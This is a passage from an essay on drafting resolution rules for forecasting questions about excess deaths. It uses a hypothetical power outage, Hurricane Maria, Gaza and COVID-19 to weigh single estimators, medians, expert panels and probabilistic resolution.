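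The ratio of indirect to direct deaths varies too much to estimate the indirect ones by multiplying the direct count by a standard factor. Indirect deaths made up about 2% of the deaths recorded for the 1998–99 war in Kosovo and a third of the excess deaths in Yemen from 2015 to 2019, according to figures that Spagat and colleagues cite. Their own survey implies about 10% for Gaza up to January 2025, though they think the share has probably risen since, and famine reached Gaza City in August 2025. One earlier projection put non-violent deaths at four times the violent ones.

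### A model resolution clause

The clause below is for a question about the two-week power cut, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths. A forecasting site could write the clause before anyone knows where an outage will happen.

> This question resolves Yes if the outage caused at least 1,000 excess deaths from all causes. The affected country's national statistics office makes the estimate, which covers every province in which most homes lost power for at least 24 hours, from the first day of the outage to 14 days after power returned. The baseline must allow for people who left the area. Twelve months after the outage began, the resolver takes the office's latest estimate and ignores later revisions. The central estimate must reach 1,000, whatever its uncertainty interval. The count is net, so days with fewer deaths than expected reduce the toll. If the office has published no suitable estimate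 by then, or has withdrawn it, three epidemiologists named in advance in this question choose by majority the published estimate that best fits these rules. If none fits, they make their own.

The resolution clause names an estimator, as literallytrevor's COVID-19 question did. Otherwise resolvers could pick any death toll they liked, as they could have done for Hurricane Maria in 2018.

The rules have to specify the area and period because small changes to either can reverse the answer, as a longer period could have done for Spain's blackout. The rule about people who left comes from Puerto Rico, where emigration lowered the baseline. It excludes evacuees who die elsewhere, so the toll is too low if many patients leave. A question about a longer disaster should count those deaths if the evacuees' new region can identify them.

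The twelve-month wait guards against early figures that are too low, as the first ones for Europe's June 2026 heatwave were, and it is long enough for late registrations to arrive in most countries with a working registry. The site's deadlines must allow for the wait. If the question covers outages up to the end of 2035, it can't resolve No on 1 January 2036 while an estimate for a December outage is still pending.

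The cut-off for revisions protects forecasters from a figure that keeps changing, as the WHO's estimate for Germany did. If an estimate is withdrawn before the cut-off, the question should go to the panel, which can decide whether the numbers are still usable, instead of automatically resolving as No. For example, *RETRACTION* reports that a journal withdrew a paper on excess deaths in Western countries. The journal's concerns included unclear reuse of other people's estimates, which is not evidence that those estimates were wrong.

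Whether a question uses the central estimate or the lower bound matters a lot near the threshold. Suppose the true toll of the power cut is 1,300 and the standard error is 207. The central estimate would reach 1,000 about 93% of the time. The lower bound would reach it only about 30% of the time, because the central estimate would have to be above roughly 1,400. A rule based on the lower bound would therefore usually resolve No even though the toll was 30% over the threshold. That may suit a court, which wants to avoid a false finding. The central estimate is better for a forecast because its errors go in both directions.

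The net rule has to cover days or weeks with fewer deaths than expected. The study of COVID-19 in Puerto Rico set these negative excesses to zero, following the method of the US National Center for Health Statistics. If three weeks have excesses of 60, −40 and 50, the net total is 70, but setting the middle week to zero makes it 110. This method tends to produce some excess even when nothing happened, because it counts random rises and ignores random falls. For a question about self-driving cars, a gross count of the people they killed might be reasonable, but it should come from crash records instead of all-cause deaths.

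The clause names the panel in advance so nobody can choose reviewers for their views on the disaster. It specifies epidemiologists because a question's creator or a site's moderators may not have the expertise to judge a baseline.

### One estimator or several

The obvious objection to this clause is that it makes the answer depend on one office's model. Forecasters would have to predict that model's errors as well as the disaster, and the WHO's German baseline shows how large such errors can be. The office may also have a reason to keep the toll low, especially if the state runs the failed power grid. Governments sometimes withhold data too, as Puerto Rico's did.

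Taking the median of several estimates reduces the effect of any one model. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* similarly averaged 16 models, because earlier estimates for the same hurricane had varied so much. But a median depends on which estimates qualify. Four of the tolls for Maria up to the end of 2017 were 1,139, 1,318, 2,098 and 4,645, with a median of about 1,700. Without the highest, which came from a household survey, the median is 1,318. A question on whether the toll exceeded 1,500 would therefore resolve Yes with the survey and No without it. Two of the four estimates also assumed that nobody had left the island, and a median doesn't remove an error that several teams share. A question that uses a median would have to list the acceptable estimators, or at least the acceptable methods, before the event.

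A panel could weigh such errors instead of averaging them. It could also notice that two Gaza estimates use the same reporting rate and not count them as separate evidence. The drawback is that forecasters must then predict how three people will judge a technical dispute. Written reasons and a fixed deadline would help, but another panel might still decide differently.

The resolver could also answer with a probability instead of Yes or No. If the estimate is 1,100 deaths with a standard error of 207, the chance that the toll reached 1,000 is about 69%, and the question could resolve at that figure. A forecaster who had said 70% would then lose almost nothing, and a small revision to the estimate would change scores only slightly. Asking for the number of deaths, as Metaculus did for US excess deaths during the pandemic, has the same advantage.

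Graded answers work only if the uncertainty interval is realistic, and the WHO's first interval for Germany was not. The answers also depend on the period the question covers. Based on the estimates for Spain's blackout, a question about 100 deaths would resolve at 83% over three days and at 42% over a week.
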